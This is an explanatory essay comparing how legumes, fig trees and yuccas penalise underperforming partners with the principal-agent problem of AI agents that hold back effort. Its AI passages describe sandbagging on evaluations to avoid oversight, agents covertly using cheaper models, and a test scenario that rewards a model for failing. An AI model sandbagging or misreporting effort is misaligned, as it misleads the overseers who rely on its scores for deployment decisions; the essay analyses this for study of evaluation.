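# Penalising hidden underperformance by results alone: host sanctions, partner choice and AI agents that hold back

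## What is hidden underperformance, and why do results not reveal it directly?

Hidden underperformance occurs when one party relies on another for work, the other puts in less than it could, and the first sees only the result. Employers face this problem with staff, and insurers with policyholders. Biologists study a version of it in partnerships between species, and computer scientists have encountered it since people began delegating work to AI systems. Because the result is often all that the first party can see, a common remedy is to penalise poor results, for example by lowering pay or changing partners.

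A pea plant's roots carry nodules, small organs that house soil bacteria called rhizobia. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which the plant uses for growth, and the plant feeds them carbon compounds made by photosynthesis (Walker, Lagunas and Gifford, 2020, *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis*). A nodule may supply very little nitrogen. Similarly, a programmer may give a job to an AI agent (a language model that works through a task with tools and little supervision) and get back weak code. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, remark that people who delegate coding to fleets of such agents do not intend to review the code line by line. The plant has supplied carbon and the programmer has paid for computing time, but both get a poor return whose cause is hidden.

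*Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) compares the employer's problem to partnerships among animals and plants, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen apply the same economics to AI agents. Little published work compares root nodules with coding agents, so most claims about that pair are inferences, and the comparison fails in some important respects.

### The parties and the terms

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. In the standard sequence, described by Leitner and Wall (2019) in *Decision-facilitating information in hidden-action setups*, the principal offers a contract, the agent accepts it and exerts some effort, and that effort and chance together produce an outcome. Both parties see the outcome, but only the agent knows the effort. This is called hidden action, or moral hazard. Rauba, Cepenas and van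 der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, distinguish it from hidden information, where the agent conceals what kind of agent it is before the deal, as the seller of a bad used car does.

In biology, a symbiont is the smaller partner that lives in or on a larger organism, its host. Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Kiers et al*, treat the host as a principal and its symbionts as agents, so at least that comparison comes from the literature.

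"Effort" is used loosely here to mean how much of its ability a partner puts into a task. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture on incentive contracts, warns against taking the word literally even for people. For a rhizobium, effort could be the share of its carbon that goes into fixing nitrogen, which takes a lot of energy. For a language model, it could be the amount of computation used to produce an answer.

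Low effort in AI systems is called shirking or sandbagging, depending on the agent's aim. Shirking is withholding effort on assigned work to save resources or pursue other aims. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a setting that encourages it, in which one agent in a team uses its own resources to make a query and the answer mainly helps the next agent in line. Sandbagging is deliberately performing below ability, especially on an evaluation. The agent aims for a low score instead of merely accepting one to save resources. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines sandbagging as the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) identifies avoiding extra oversight or intervention as a common motive.

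In biology, a host sanction is a reaction to a poor outcome that lowers the symbiont's survival or reproduction. Researchers disagree about whether this is punishment. Weyl and colleagues use that word only for hosts that infer what a symbiont did in order to punish cheaters. When a host simply directs resources to where they benefit it, they call this partner fidelity feedback, meaning that the benefit or harm a symbiont causes returns to it through the host's condition. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* describes the beneficial case, in which a plant or root fungus that receives more grows larger and then has more to send back.

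Partner choice means selecting or rejecting a partner before the exchange begins, or leaving for another one. Hammerstein and Noë use the term more broadly, counting sanctions as a special form of partner choice, while *Lotus japonicus alters in planta fitness of Mesorhizobium loti* places it at the stage when the nodule is still forming. The narrower sense is more useful for judging what a penalty adds, because choosing a partner in advance doesn't require judging how hard it worked.

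### One score, several causes

Holmström writes the outcome as $x = x(e, \varepsilon)$, where $e$ is the effort that the principal cannot observe and $\varepsilon$ covers what the agent does not control, such as market conditions or errors of measurement. In his model both parties agree beforehand on how likely each outcome is at each level of effort, so the agent's ability holds no secret. With plants and AI systems it often does, and ability needs a term of its own. A simple version is:

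$$\text{outcome} = \text{ability} \times \text{effort} + \text{chance}$$

Ability is what the partner would deliver at full effort in ordinary conditions, effort is a fraction between 0 and 1, and chance raises or lowers the result. For example, a coding agent's result might be 60 tasks passed out of 100.

| Cause | Ability | Effort | Chance | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 60 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
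| Low effort | 90 | 2/3 | 0 | 60 |
| Bad luck | 90 | 1 | −30 | 60 |

A mixture of causes can also produce a score of 60, such as an ability of 80, an effort of 7/8 and a loss of 10 to bad luck. The programmer sees only the score and can't work out ability, effort and luck from it.

A nodule that supplies little nitrogen may likewise reflect low ability, bad luck or holding back. Walker and colleagues give an example of low ability. A strain of *Sinorhizobium meliloti* that is a natural partner of alfalfa can also form working nodules on a close relative, barrel medic, but it fixes nitrogen there much less efficiently than barrel medic's natural partners do. The strain need not be holding anything back. An example of bad luck would be healthy bacteria that fix no nitrogen because the air around them contains none.

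Biologists often ignore the distinction. In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) call a microbe a cheater if it does not return a comparable benefit. They simulate cheating both with mutants that lack part of the nitrogen-fixing enzyme and by replacing the nitrogen in the air with argon. In the table's terms, the mutant has low ability and the bacterium in argon has bad luck. In this literature, "cheater" describes what a microbe returns and implies nothing about its effort.

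Collecting more results helps with only part of the problem. Over many tasks, good and bad luck tend to cancel out, provided they are about equally common. But an agent with an ability of 60 at full effort (60 × 1) and one with an ability of 90 at two-thirds effort (90 × 2/3) will still average the same result, however many tasks they attempt.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, give the relation a form better suited to language models. Their formula for the quality of an answer is $q = M(1 - e^{-kx})$, where $M$ is the model's capability ceiling, $x$ is the number of tokens (the small units of text in which a model works) it uses on the task, and $k$ sets how quickly extra tokens stop helping. A model with a ceiling of 90% accuracy that stops early, at $kx \approx 1.1$, reaches 60%. A model with a ceiling of 61% also reaches 60% if it continues to $kx \approx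 4.1$, which at equal $k$ means nearly four times as many tokens. The user sees 60% either way. In their setup, the agent also chooses which language model to run and may covertly pick a cheaper one, which makes low ability part of the hidden action. This choice has no obvious match in the nodule.

Even when a worker's ability is known, a single bad result is weak evidence of low effort. Rauba and colleagues imagine a gold mine whose owner cannot watch the worker. Hard work yields a good find with probability 2/3, and shirking yields one with probability 1/3. Suppose, for illustration, that three of thirty workers shirk. On average, two of the three shirkers have a poor find, and so do nine of the twenty-seven who work hard. An owner who fires everyone with a poor find therefore dismisses eleven people, including nine false positives who worked hard.

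In special cases, results can prove that an agent held back. Holmström describes one in which the effect of bad luck has a known limit, so an agent at full effort can never fall below a certain outcome, and anything lower proves slacking. If everyone knew that the coding agent's ability was 90 and that bad luck could lower its score by at most 10 tasks, a score of 60 would show that it had held back. Both facts are hard to establish. Leitner and Wall note that the principal cannot perfectly work out effort from the outcome without knowing what chance contributed.

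The missing ability figure is called reference performance. It is an estimate of what the partner would deliver at full effort, and a shortfall is judged against it. *Propensities Please* (2026) says sandbagging is hard to detect partly because it can only be measured against a capability that may be unknown.

### Three aims of a penalty

A person who penalises poor results may want to improve results, reduce shirking, or find out whether the partner held back. People often confuse these aims, but a penalty can achieve the first two without helping at all with the third.

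Dropping a poor performer can improve results even when the cause of its poor performance is unknown. A programmer who replaces an agent that passed 60 tasks with one that passes 85 gets better code, even if the first agent was doing all it could. Likewise, a plant that stops feeding an unproductive nodule saves carbon whatever the reason for the low yield. Hammerstein and Noë suggest that some sanctions began this way. Yucca plants, for example, abort flowers in which a pollinating moth has laid too many eggs. The first plants to do so would have gained nothing from the effect on moth evolution, so the response presumably arose as a by-product of a more general mechanism for cutting off damaged flowers.

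If a results-based scheme deters all shirking, every worker it penalises is a false positive. In the gold mine, workers on a fixed wage shirk, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. If the owner instead pays $100 for a good find and nothing for a poor one, workers do better by working hard, and expected profit rises to about $1,433. Of the workers who respond to the bonus by working hard, one in three still has a poor find and goes unpaid, although the owner, who designed the contract, knows that this worker did not shirk. Paying anyway would defeat the purpose, because workers who expected it would be back on a fixed wage. Holmström finds the same thing in the general model. The best contract pays less when the outcome is evidence against high effort, as if the principal were inferring effort like a statistician, but the principal already knows that the agent is choosing high effort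 and there is "nothing to infer".

Evaluators need to know why an agent did badly when the cause determines what to do next. A weak agent needs replacing or further training, a shirking one needs different incentives, and an unlucky one needs only another try. Knowing the cause matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, where the evaluator wants an accurate score rather than a high one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* warns that sandbagging on such tests distorts later decisions about deployment and governance. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) treats distinguishing sandbagging from incompetence as essential to trustworthy evaluation. Penalising low scores might raise them, but the evaluator would still not know whether the new scores were the model's best.

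### Where bacteria and AI agents differ

Sanctions can change bacteria only through selection, because bacteria do not foresee penalties. Strains that return little leave fewer descendants, so the population shifts over generations. "Deterring" a bacterium is shorthand for this process. Strains can differ greatly in how many descendants they leave, since according to Chen and colleagues a single rhizobial cell can give rise to many millions in a nodule within a few weeks.

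An AI system may respond to a penalty that it has only read about, and *Propensities Please* includes a test scenario based on this possibility. The prompt casts the model as an assistant on a data-science platform and states that any version answering more than 10 of 20 questions correctly will lose its ability to plan an analysis in steps, check its results and run code. The model has already answered 10. This scenario penalises success, unlike a legume, which penalises poor performance in its nodules. Safety evaluators may have good reason to restrict a model that scores high on a dangerous skill, but the rule gives the model a reason to fail if it can reason about the rule and is disposed to avoid being changed.

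Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that how far AI agents respond to incentives is less clear than with human workers and depends on the agents' training. They still model the agents as weighing payment against cost, and admit that this partly conflates an agent with the company that provides it. A user who withholds payment may therefore put pressure on the company without affecting the AI model itself.

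Copying also affects how many of the copies a penalty reaches. A plant that starves a nodule harms all the founding cell's descendants inside it, but a user who dismisses an AI agent leaves other copies of the same model running elsewhere, unless the developer withdraws or alters the model itself.

A plant can affect which bacteria multiply but cannot rewrite a bacterium to make it more generous, whereas developers can change an AI agent directly. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that an agent's "utility", the thing it acts to maximise, can be programmed or trained, which in principle allows better control than an employer has over staff. But a developer who retrains an agent on its scores alone starts from the same 60 out of 100 as the programmer did, and still has to guess which row of the table explains it.

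## How does a plant penalise bacteria whose effort it cannot see?

A legume is in much the same position as that developer. It cannot detect why a nodule supplies little nitrogen, but it responds to the shortage anyway. Several species restrict what an unproductive nodule receives, and in the best-known experiment this roughly halved the bacteria's reproduction. Other experiments have found no such reduction, so for some species it is still unclear whether the response affects the bacteria's reproduction.

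### From the soil to the nodule and back

The exchange starts when a root short of nitrogen releases flavonoids, compounds that nearby rhizobia can detect. As Walker and colleagues describe, the bacteria then move towards the root and release signalling molecules called Nod factors. If receptors on the root recognise these, a root hair curls and traps some of the bacteria. A thin tube called an infection thread grows inwards from the curl, and the bacteria advance along it by dividing near its tip. Meanwhile, cells deeper in the root begin to divide and form the nodule.

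The bacteria leave the thread wrapped in a membrane that the plant supplies, and many of them turn into bacteroids, the form that fixes nitrogen. Bacteroids use the enzyme nitrogenase to make ammonia for the plant, and the plant supplies them with carbon in small compounds called dicarboxylates. According to *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, this exchange continues until the plant has the nitrogen it needs. The nodule then ages and breaks down, and bacteria that can still divide presumably return to the soil. A strain's reward is the number of living bacteria it returns to the soil.

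Which bacteria produce the next generation depends on the plant. In soybean nodules, bacteroids can start dividing again after they have fixed nitrogen. In pea, alfalfa and barrel medic they cannot, so the next generation comes from bacteria in the same nodule that never became bacteroids.

A late penalty may miss bacteria that have already left the nodule. *Development of the reproductive population of nitrogen-fixing symbiotic bacteria* (2025) traced dividing bacteria in alfalfa nodules, which keep growing at the tip. At three to four months, dividing cells were present throughout the nodule. By twelve months, they were mostly confined to the branched tips, and the older parts had collapsed. Bacteria may therefore be able to escape from the old end while the tip is still fixing nitrogen.

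### Why fixing less can pay

Rhizobia use carbon to fix far more nitrogen than they need. A strain that fixed less could use the saved carbon for its own growth. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* gives two reasons why such a strain might succeed. Plants pick up rhizobia from the soil instead of inheriting them from a parent, so the bacteria's interests do not fully match the plant's. And several strains usually infect the same plant, so a strain that fixes nothing can still live off a host that the others supply with nitrogen. Denison, Ratcliff and colleagues (2007), in *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions*, call this a potential tragedy of the commons, because each strain alone loses the carbon it uses for fixation but shares the benefit with its competitors.

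A small model with invented numbers shows how large the temptation can be. Suppose ten strains share a plant, with one nodule each. Strain $i$ spends a fraction $f_i$ of its carbon on fixing nitrogen and the rest on reproduction. The plant grows better when the average fraction $\bar f$ is higher, and it gives every nodule the same amount of carbon, $1 + 4\bar f$. The strain's reproduction is then:

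$$w_i = (1 - f_i)(1 + 4\bar f)$$

The table starts from ten strains that each spend 30% of their carbon on fixation.

| Situation | Reproduction of a strain that fixes | Reproduction of a strain that does not |
|---|---|---|
| All ten strains fix | 1.54 | – |
| One strain stops, and the plant treats all nodules alike | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| One strain stops, and the plant halves its carbon | 1.46 | 1.04 |
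| All ten strains stop | – | 1.00 |

The strain that stops fixing nitrogen frees 30% of its carbon but suffers only its share of the damage to the plant, so it does better than before and much better than its neighbours. Its descendants spread, and eventually every strain is worse off than when all fixed nitrogen. If one strain held all ten nodules, stopping would cut its reproduction from 1.54 to 1.00.

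Halving the carbon supply to the nodule that stopped fixing nitrogen reverses the ranking. In this model, any cut of more than 30% would do, because the strain saves 30% by not fixing. The plant needs no information about why the nitrogen didn't arrive.

Stuart West and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2002 with fuller models. In these models, bacteria evolved to fix appreciable amounts of nitrogen only if plants gave more resources to the nodules that fixed more, or kept those nodules alive for longer. The benefits of helping the shared plant grow, or of enriching the nearby soil for related bacteria, were not enough to favour much fixation.

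### Soybeans in argon

Ford Denison's group at the University of California, Davis, and a colleague in Edinburgh tested whether real plants do this in an experiment published in 2003. They needed bacteria that didn't fix nitrogen but were otherwise normal, and a mutant strain might have differed in other ways. So they took a strain that usually cooperates with soybeans and replaced the nitrogen in the air around it with argon, an inert gas. Ordinary air is about 80% nitrogen and 20% oxygen. The group left only about 0.03% nitrogen and estimated that fixation fell to about 1% of its normal rate.

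The bacteria in argon no longer spent resources on fixation, so they should have multiplied faster if soybeans treated all nodules alike, but less if soybeans sanctioned failure. The group made the comparison at three scales.

| Scale | What the group compared | Time of harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plant | 11 pairs of plants, one in air and one in argon | Three months after planting |
| Half of the root system | 12 plants with roots divided between two sealed chambers | Five weeks after transplanting |
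| Single nodule | Nodules of equal size on the same plant, in six repeats | After ten days of treatment |

At every scale, the nodules in argon had fewer living bacteria at the end. Overall, preventing fixation cut the bacteria's reproductive success by about 50%. In the whole-plant and half-root tests, about twice as many bacteria reached the surrounding sand or water in the fixing treatment as in the argon treatment. Bacteria that had fixed nitrogen also survived better during a further five months in sterile sand.

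The whole-plant test is the weakest evidence for a targeted response. Every nodule on those plants had failed, so the plants were short of nitrogen and might have had less to give. In the other two tests, each plant had working and failing nodules at the same time, so a plant-wide shortage alone would not explain why the failing ones ended up lighter.

The group proposed that the plant may penalise the bacteria by reducing their oxygen supply. Bacteria in a nodule need oxygen to respire, and the plant controls how easily it gets in. Within 48 hours of the switch to argon, the failing nodules had become less permeable to oxygen and contained less of it. A carbon shortage severe enough to limit respiration would have raised the oxygen level inside the nodules, because bacteria with less fuel use less oxygen.

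The group calculated that the bacteria's poor growth was unlikely to be due to their own shortage of nitrogen rather than to anything the plant did. In normal air, bacteroids fix enough nitrogen to double their numbers in less than an hour. Even at 1% of that rate, they would have fixed enough over the ten-day test to quadruple their numbers.

The experimenters caused the bacteria's failure to fix nitrogen, so every nodule the plants penalised in this experiment was a false positive. UC Davis's *Cooperation is a No-brainer for Symbiotic Bacteria* described the treatment as forcing the bacteria to shirk, but bacteria with no nitrogen to fix are not withholding any. The soybeans responded to the missing nitrogen, and the result gives no reason to think they detected the bacteria's effort.

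Such a crude response probably does a wild soybean little harm. Nitrogen is abundant in air, so a nodule outside a laboratory will seldom fail for lack of it. More often the strain itself will be the cause. It may fix little nitrogen because its enzyme is faulty or because it diverts carbon to its own growth. The strain's descendants inherit either trait, so a penalty on poor results makes both traits rarer, whether or not it counts as punishment.

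### Partial failure

Bacteria could exploit a plant that reacted only to total failure. If the plant gave a full supply to every nodule above 20% of full output, the most successful strain would be one that fixed nitrogen at just over 20%. *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* (Oono, Muller and colleagues, 2020) states that sanctions have to respond to small differences where even slightly less helpful strains could gain by diverting resources to themselves. It also distinguishes sanctions that limit a nodule's growth, and therefore how many bacteria it holds, from those that limit how much carbon each bacterium stores for later use.

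Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006), in *Measured sanctions*, looked for a graded response in soybeans. They adjusted the nitrogen in the gas so that rhizobia fixed it at about 1%, 17%, 33%, 50% and 100% of their potential. The bacteria's reproductive success rose with their fixation rate, which suggests that the plants penalised a moderate shortfall less than a severe one. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because a sudden threshold between 1% and 100% would also produce one. But Denison and colleagues also report partial sanctions at intermediate fixation rates in soybean.

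The evidence from other plants is less consistent. *Lotus japonicus alters in planta fitness of Mesorhizobium loti* studied a small legume common in laboratories. In a growth chamber, the bacteria's success rose continuously with the benefit they gave the plant, but in a greenhouse the relationship was not statistically significant. Pea plants may sanction a mediocre strain or spare it, depending on which other strains the plant carries.

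Even if a plant supplied each nodule with carbon in strict proportion to the nitrogen it delivered, this would not favour full effort. A strain that used a fraction $f$ of its carbon for fixation would reproduce in proportion to $f(1-f)$, which is highest when $f$ is one half. Beyond that point, the extra carbon it received would not make up for the extra carbon it used.

The severity of sanctions may also depend on whether the plant has another source of nitrogen. When Kiers and colleagues added nitrate, a form of nitrogen that plants can take up directly, the sanctions became more severe, possibly because a plant with another supply loses less by cutting off a poor nodule. However, *Nitrogen fertilization nullifies host sanctions against non-fixing rhizobia* (2025) found the reverse in *Lotus japonicus*. Fertilised plants invested less in the symbiosis as a whole and no longer favoured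 good nodules over poor ones.

### When the bacteria that fix nitrogen cannot reproduce

In soybean, the bacteria that failed to fix nitrogen might themselves have left descendants. In peas and alfalfa, the bacteroids that fix nitrogen leave no descendants, so starving them has no direct effect on evolution. A sanction can select against a strain only if it reaches the bacteroids' clonemates, the genetically identical bacteria in the same nodule that can still reproduce.

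The review *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand* recounts how biologists extended the idea of sanctions to plants such as pea and alfalfa. Ryoko Oono and colleagues tested the idea on these two species in 2011. When the bacteroids in a nodule failed to fix nitrogen, the plant severely reduced the success of the undifferentiated bacteria beside them, which do not fix nitrogen themselves. This still penalises the strain, because the undifferentiated bacteria carry the same genes as the bacteroids that failed. *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* reports that peas sanction whole nodules, which also helps because a response aimed at single bacteroids would leave their clonemates untouched.

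Chen and colleagues examined what happens inside such nodules in barrel medic, another species whose bacteroids cannot reproduce. Besides the mutants and the bacteria in argon, they studied plants that carried normal bacteria but received heavy doses of nitrogen fertiliser. In all three groups the nodules lost much of their pink colour, which comes from leghaemoglobin, a protein that carries oxygen.

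The nodules with mutant bacteria had fewer infected cells, and the zone where fixation normally takes place had shrunk drastically. Starch had built up in large parts of the nodule, which suggests that the plant was storing carbon in its own cells instead of passing it to the bacteria. Chemical measurements supported this interpretation. Sugar levels fell in all three groups, as did levels of succinic acid, one of the compounds that feed bacteroids, although the fall in succinic acid was not statistically significant in argon.

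The plants also switched from tolerating the bacteria to resisting them. A healthy nodule suppresses many of the plant's defences against microbes. In the sanctioned nodules, 117 plant proteins that are normally kept at low levels in nodules became more abundant, including several kinds that plants use against disease. Another 176 that are normally abundant declined. Proteins associated with ageing generally increased. Many of the bacteria whose development the plant had stopped were still alive.

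Plants whose bacteria fixed no nitrogen formed more nodules than the controls. These plants restricted each failing nodule but kept making new ones, which in natural soil might bring in a better strain.

Chen and colleagues did not count how many bacteria would have returned to the soil. They say the metabolic changes are likely to affect the bacteria's reproduction, but they did not show that it fell. Their fertilised plants are another example of hosts penalising bacteria that were not at fault. These bacteria could fix nitrogen normally, but the plants already had enough and withdrew support from them too.

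### Experiments that found no sanction

*Experimental and modelling approach to the legume-Rhizobium interaction* reports a direct test of sanctions in soybean. The researchers gave each plant two strains, one that fixed nitrogen and a mutant derived from it that lacked nitrogenase activity but formed nodules just as well. They checked the viability of the bacteria in the nodules and found no evidence that the plants sanctioned the mutant. The result matters because the test used the same crop as the argon experiment and came closer to natural conditions, with each plant hosting a productive and an unproductive strain together. *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand* cites several reports of similar results, from soybean and from barrel medic's genus, in which mutations that stopped fixation did not necessarily harm the bacteria's reproduction.

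Experimental results are more consistent for nodules than for the bacteria inside them. Blocking fixation in part of a root system quickly slows the growth of the nodules there, according to the same review, and nodules with non-fixing strains are generally small. *Managing Friends and Foes* examined more than 13,000 pea nodules. On plants with a single strain, nodules that fixed nitrogen were 21% larger than those that did not, and the gap widened when a plant carried both a fixing and a non-fixing strain. Researchers dispute whether smaller nodules also release fewer living bacteria into the soil.

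Differences in method could explain part of the disagreement. Argon stops fixation in bacteria that were already fixing nitrogen or could have done so, whereas mutants never fix any. A plant might react more strongly to a fall in supply than to a supply that never began. The studies also measure bacterial success differently. A small nodule may hold few bacteria, all of them viable, so a viability test could miss a loss that counting the bacteria in the whole nodule would reveal.

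The timing of the count may matter too. *Spatio-temporal control of mutualism in legumes helps spread symbiotic nitrogen fixation* used a design much like that of the negative soybean study. The researchers gave *Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, equal numbers of two strains that differed only in one nitrogenase gene and a fluorescent marker, and counted living bacteria in each nodule over several weeks. The fixing strain gained its advantage gradually, so a single early count would have understated the difference.

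Even a careful count of the bacteria in a nodule can be misleading. *Development of the reproductive population of nitrogen-fixing symbiotic bacteria* reports that alfalfa nodules yielded about ten times fewer reproductive bacteria after surface sterilisation, a loss linked to a gap in the nodule's protective layer at the growing tip. Denison and colleagues add that slow escape from the nodule and predation can leave far fewer bacteria in the soil than the nodule contained. When they wrote, it was not known whether good and bad strains suffered these losses equally. None of these explanations is enough to dismiss the negative results, and no single experiment has followed competing strains through the whole cycle in all the species concerned.

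Work on natural mixtures of strains suggests that plants do select among strains, but often weakly. *Alfalfa varieties can weakly choose beneficial nitrogen-fixing bacteria* describes a test with 117 strains from the nodules of three alfalfa varieties. The varieties enriched the more beneficial strains, but only slightly. In barrel medic, *Genetic variation in host selectivity and adaptive strain enrichment in legume-rhizobia symbiosis* (2026) reports that selectivity was imperfect and varied with the plant's genes. Experiments may therefore conflict partly because they used different plants, and a sanction measured in one variety is poor evidence about another.

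### Fig trees and yuccas

Fig trees provide clearer evidence, because researchers can count the offspring of a single partner. A fig is hollow, with flowers on the inside. A female wasp enters it, lays eggs in some of the flowers and dies there, and her offspring later carry pollen to another tree. In some fig species, the wasps gather pollen deliberately and place it on the flowers, which takes 2–5% of their time inside the fig. In others, pollen sticks to the wasps as they leave, so pollination takes no effort.

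In *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, Jandér and Herre (2010) studied six fig species in Panama, four actively pollinated and two passively pollinated. They produced wasps without pollen by removing the male flowers before the female wasps emerged, then put one wasp into each fig. As in the argon experiment, the researchers had made it impossible for the partner to succeed.

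All four actively pollinated species penalised the wasps that brought no pollen. The trees aborted more of the unpollinated figs, which killed every larva inside, and fewer offspring developed in the figs that survived. These two effects multiply, so in the strictest species, *Ficus citrifolia*, a wasp without pollen had 0.14% of the reproductive success of a wasp with pollen. *Ficus popenoei* was the most lenient.

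| Measure | *F. citrifolia* | *F. popenoei* |
|---|---|---|
| Unpollinated figs that matured, relative to pollinated figs | 2.8% | 78% |
| Offspring in each unpollinated fig that matured, relative to pollinated figs | 4.9% | 88% |
| Reproductive success of a lone wasp without pollen, relative to one with pollen | 0.14% | 67% |
| Wasps that were alone in their fig | 52% | 6.9% |

Jandér and Herre then examined wild wasps. In *F. popenoei*, the species with the weakest sanctions, about 5% of wasps carried no pollen, compared with about 0.5% in the other three actively pollinated species. Four species are too few to show that weak sanctions caused the higher rate of cheating. The wasps of *F. popenoei* also rarely had a fig to themselves, so another wasp's pollen could protect one that had brought none. The tree responds to the state of the fig, which depends on all the wasps that share it.

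The passively pollinated species showed no sign of sanctions, and all 2,151 wasps that the researchers examined from these trees carried pollen. When pollination takes no effort, a wasp gains nothing by omitting it, and a tree gains little by penalising wasps that do.

Yuccas abort flowers that contain too many moth eggs and flowers that the moths have pollinated too little. Jandér and Herre cite Olle Pellmyr and Chad Huth's 1994 study, among others, for this finding. A moth that pollinates well can therefore still lose its brood by laying too many eggs. Like the fig, the yucca flower houses the partner's young, so the plant can penalise the moth, even after it has left, by withdrawing support from the flower.

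## Is this punishment, or does a poor partner simply earn less?

Yuccas may have evolved to drop flowers overloaded with moth eggs because this makes cheating moths rarer, or they may simply stop feeding flowers that would produce too few seeds to justify the resources. The distinction matters to anyone who enforces by results, because punishing cheats requires some way to tell them from partners that failed for other reasons, while dropping an unproductive partner requires only an estimate of what it will return.

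### Two reasons to cut a partner off

Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2010), in *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism*, used the economics of employment contracts to separate these explanations.

Under partner fidelity feedback, the host does whatever best serves its own future growth and reproduction. It keeps or sheds a damaged part depending on the resources needed to keep it and what it would still contribute, regardless of the effect on the symbiont. *I'll get mine, Jack*, a Harvard news article about the work, compares a cheating symbiont to infertile soil and a helpful one to a patch of sunlight. A plant grows less into infertile soil and more into sunlight without judging either, so a symbiont can still benefit from helping the plant.

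Host sanctions, in Weyl and colleagues' strict sense, require the host to infer cheating and punish it even at a cost to itself. This involves what game theorists call commitment. An employer may threaten to sack anyone who slacks, but during a harvest a slack worker is often better than none. The threat deters only if the employer will carry it out anyway. A plant makes no threats, so natural selection would have to build the costly response into it.

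An invented example shows when the two mechanisms differ. Suppose that keeping a nodule takes 2 units of a plant's resources. One plant invests only in nodules that return more than they take, and another only punishes cheating.

| Nodule | Value of its nitrogen to the plant | Plant that only invests where it pays | Plant that only punishes cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort, poor soil | 5 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
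| Very low effort, poor soil | 1 | Closes it | Closes it |
| Reduced effort, poor soil | 3 | Keeps it | Closes it and forgoes a gain of 1 |
| Full effort, nitrogen-rich soil | 1 | Closes it | Keeps it at a loss of 1 |

A plant that punishes poor partners and one that simply gives them less would both close a nodule that returns almost nothing, so an experiment with bacteria that fix no nitrogen can't distinguish the two. Weyl and colleagues likewise argue that both theories require the host's response to hurt the cheater, so showing that it does is not enough to establish punishment.

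Two better tests follow from the definitions. If a host cuts off a cheating partner that is still worth keeping, that would be evidence of punishment, and if it cuts off a cooperative partner that is no longer worth keeping, that would be evidence of feedback. Evidence of feedback would not rule out punishment, though, because a plant that closes good nodules in rich soil might also punish bad ones.

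Weyl and colleagues compared their theory with published data on legumes and yuccas and concluded that the data fitted feedback but not sanctions. In their model of how hosts and symbionts evolve together, sanctions that reduced the host's own fitness were also unlikely to arise from scratch. One possible obstacle is that if closing a nodule harms a legume, the harm is immediate, while neighbouring plants share the benefit of any improvement in the soil's bacteria.

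### What cheap nitrogen does to a good nodule

The case for feedback depends on the prediction about rich soil. Weyl and colleagues expect hosts to shut down nodules when rhizobia cheat, and also when the soil supplies enough nitrogen, even if the bacteria are still fixing nitrogen at first. The fertilised barrel medic plants that Chen and colleagues studied did this.

Oono and colleagues tested a subtler case, in which both partners fix nitrogen but one keeps more carbon for itself. They grew common beans with an ordinary strain of *Rhizobium etli* and a mutant that cannot make PHB, a fatty substance that can help bacteria survive and reproduce later. The ordinary strain stores some of its carbon as PHB and fixes less nitrogen than the mutant for the carbon it burns. It is therefore the mediocre partner, and its PHB directly measures what it gains from this.

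This design avoids a weakness of experiments that replace nitrogen with argon. As Oono and colleagues point out, working nitrogenase keeps using energy without nitrogen gas, making hydrogen instead. Bacteria in argon may therefore save little by failing to fix nitrogen, unlike a strain that diverts carbon into storage.

The researchers divided each plant's roots between two halves of a pouch. Some plants had the same strain on both halves, and others had a different strain on each. The plants received no nitrate, a low dose or a high dose (5 millimoles per litre). After seven weeks, the researchers weighed a sample of the nodules.

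| Strain | Other half of the roots | Average nodule weight without nitrate | Average nodule weight with high nitrate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | Same strain | 2.5 mg | 1.9 mg | −24% |
| Mediocre | Efficient strain | 3.1 mg | 1.6 mg | −48% |
| Efficient | Same strain | 4.1 mg | 2.7 mg | −34% |
| Efficient | Mediocre strain | 4.3 mg | 1.9 mg | −56% |

Nitrate reduced the nodule weights of both strains, and the efficient strain lost at least as much as the mediocre one. The efficient strain was no less cooperative than before, but the plants had another source of nitrogen and so invested less in both strains' nodules, as the feedback explanation predicts.

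Nitrate also weakened the penalty for being mediocre, at least as measured by nodule size. On unfertilised plants with both strains, the mediocre strain's nodules were lighter, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08). With nitrate, there was no detectable difference. If smaller nodules mean fewer descendants, fertiliser could help mediocre strains spread through a field. But on plants with both strains, the mediocre strain also stored less PHB when nitrate was added (0.08 picograms per cell, down from 0.17), so it gained less from holding carbon back. The experiment did not establish which effect matters more for the strain's reproduction.

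Oono and colleagues expected a plant to be harsher towards the mediocre strain when it also hosted an efficient one, because the efficient strain gives the plant another source of nitrogen. But without nitrate, the mediocre strain's nodules were, if anything, slightly heavier on shared plants. The beans may still have been too short of nitrogen to be selective, because the efficient strain forms nodules slowly. Even on shared plants with high nitrate, the efficient strain had about 29 nodules to the mediocre strain's 98.

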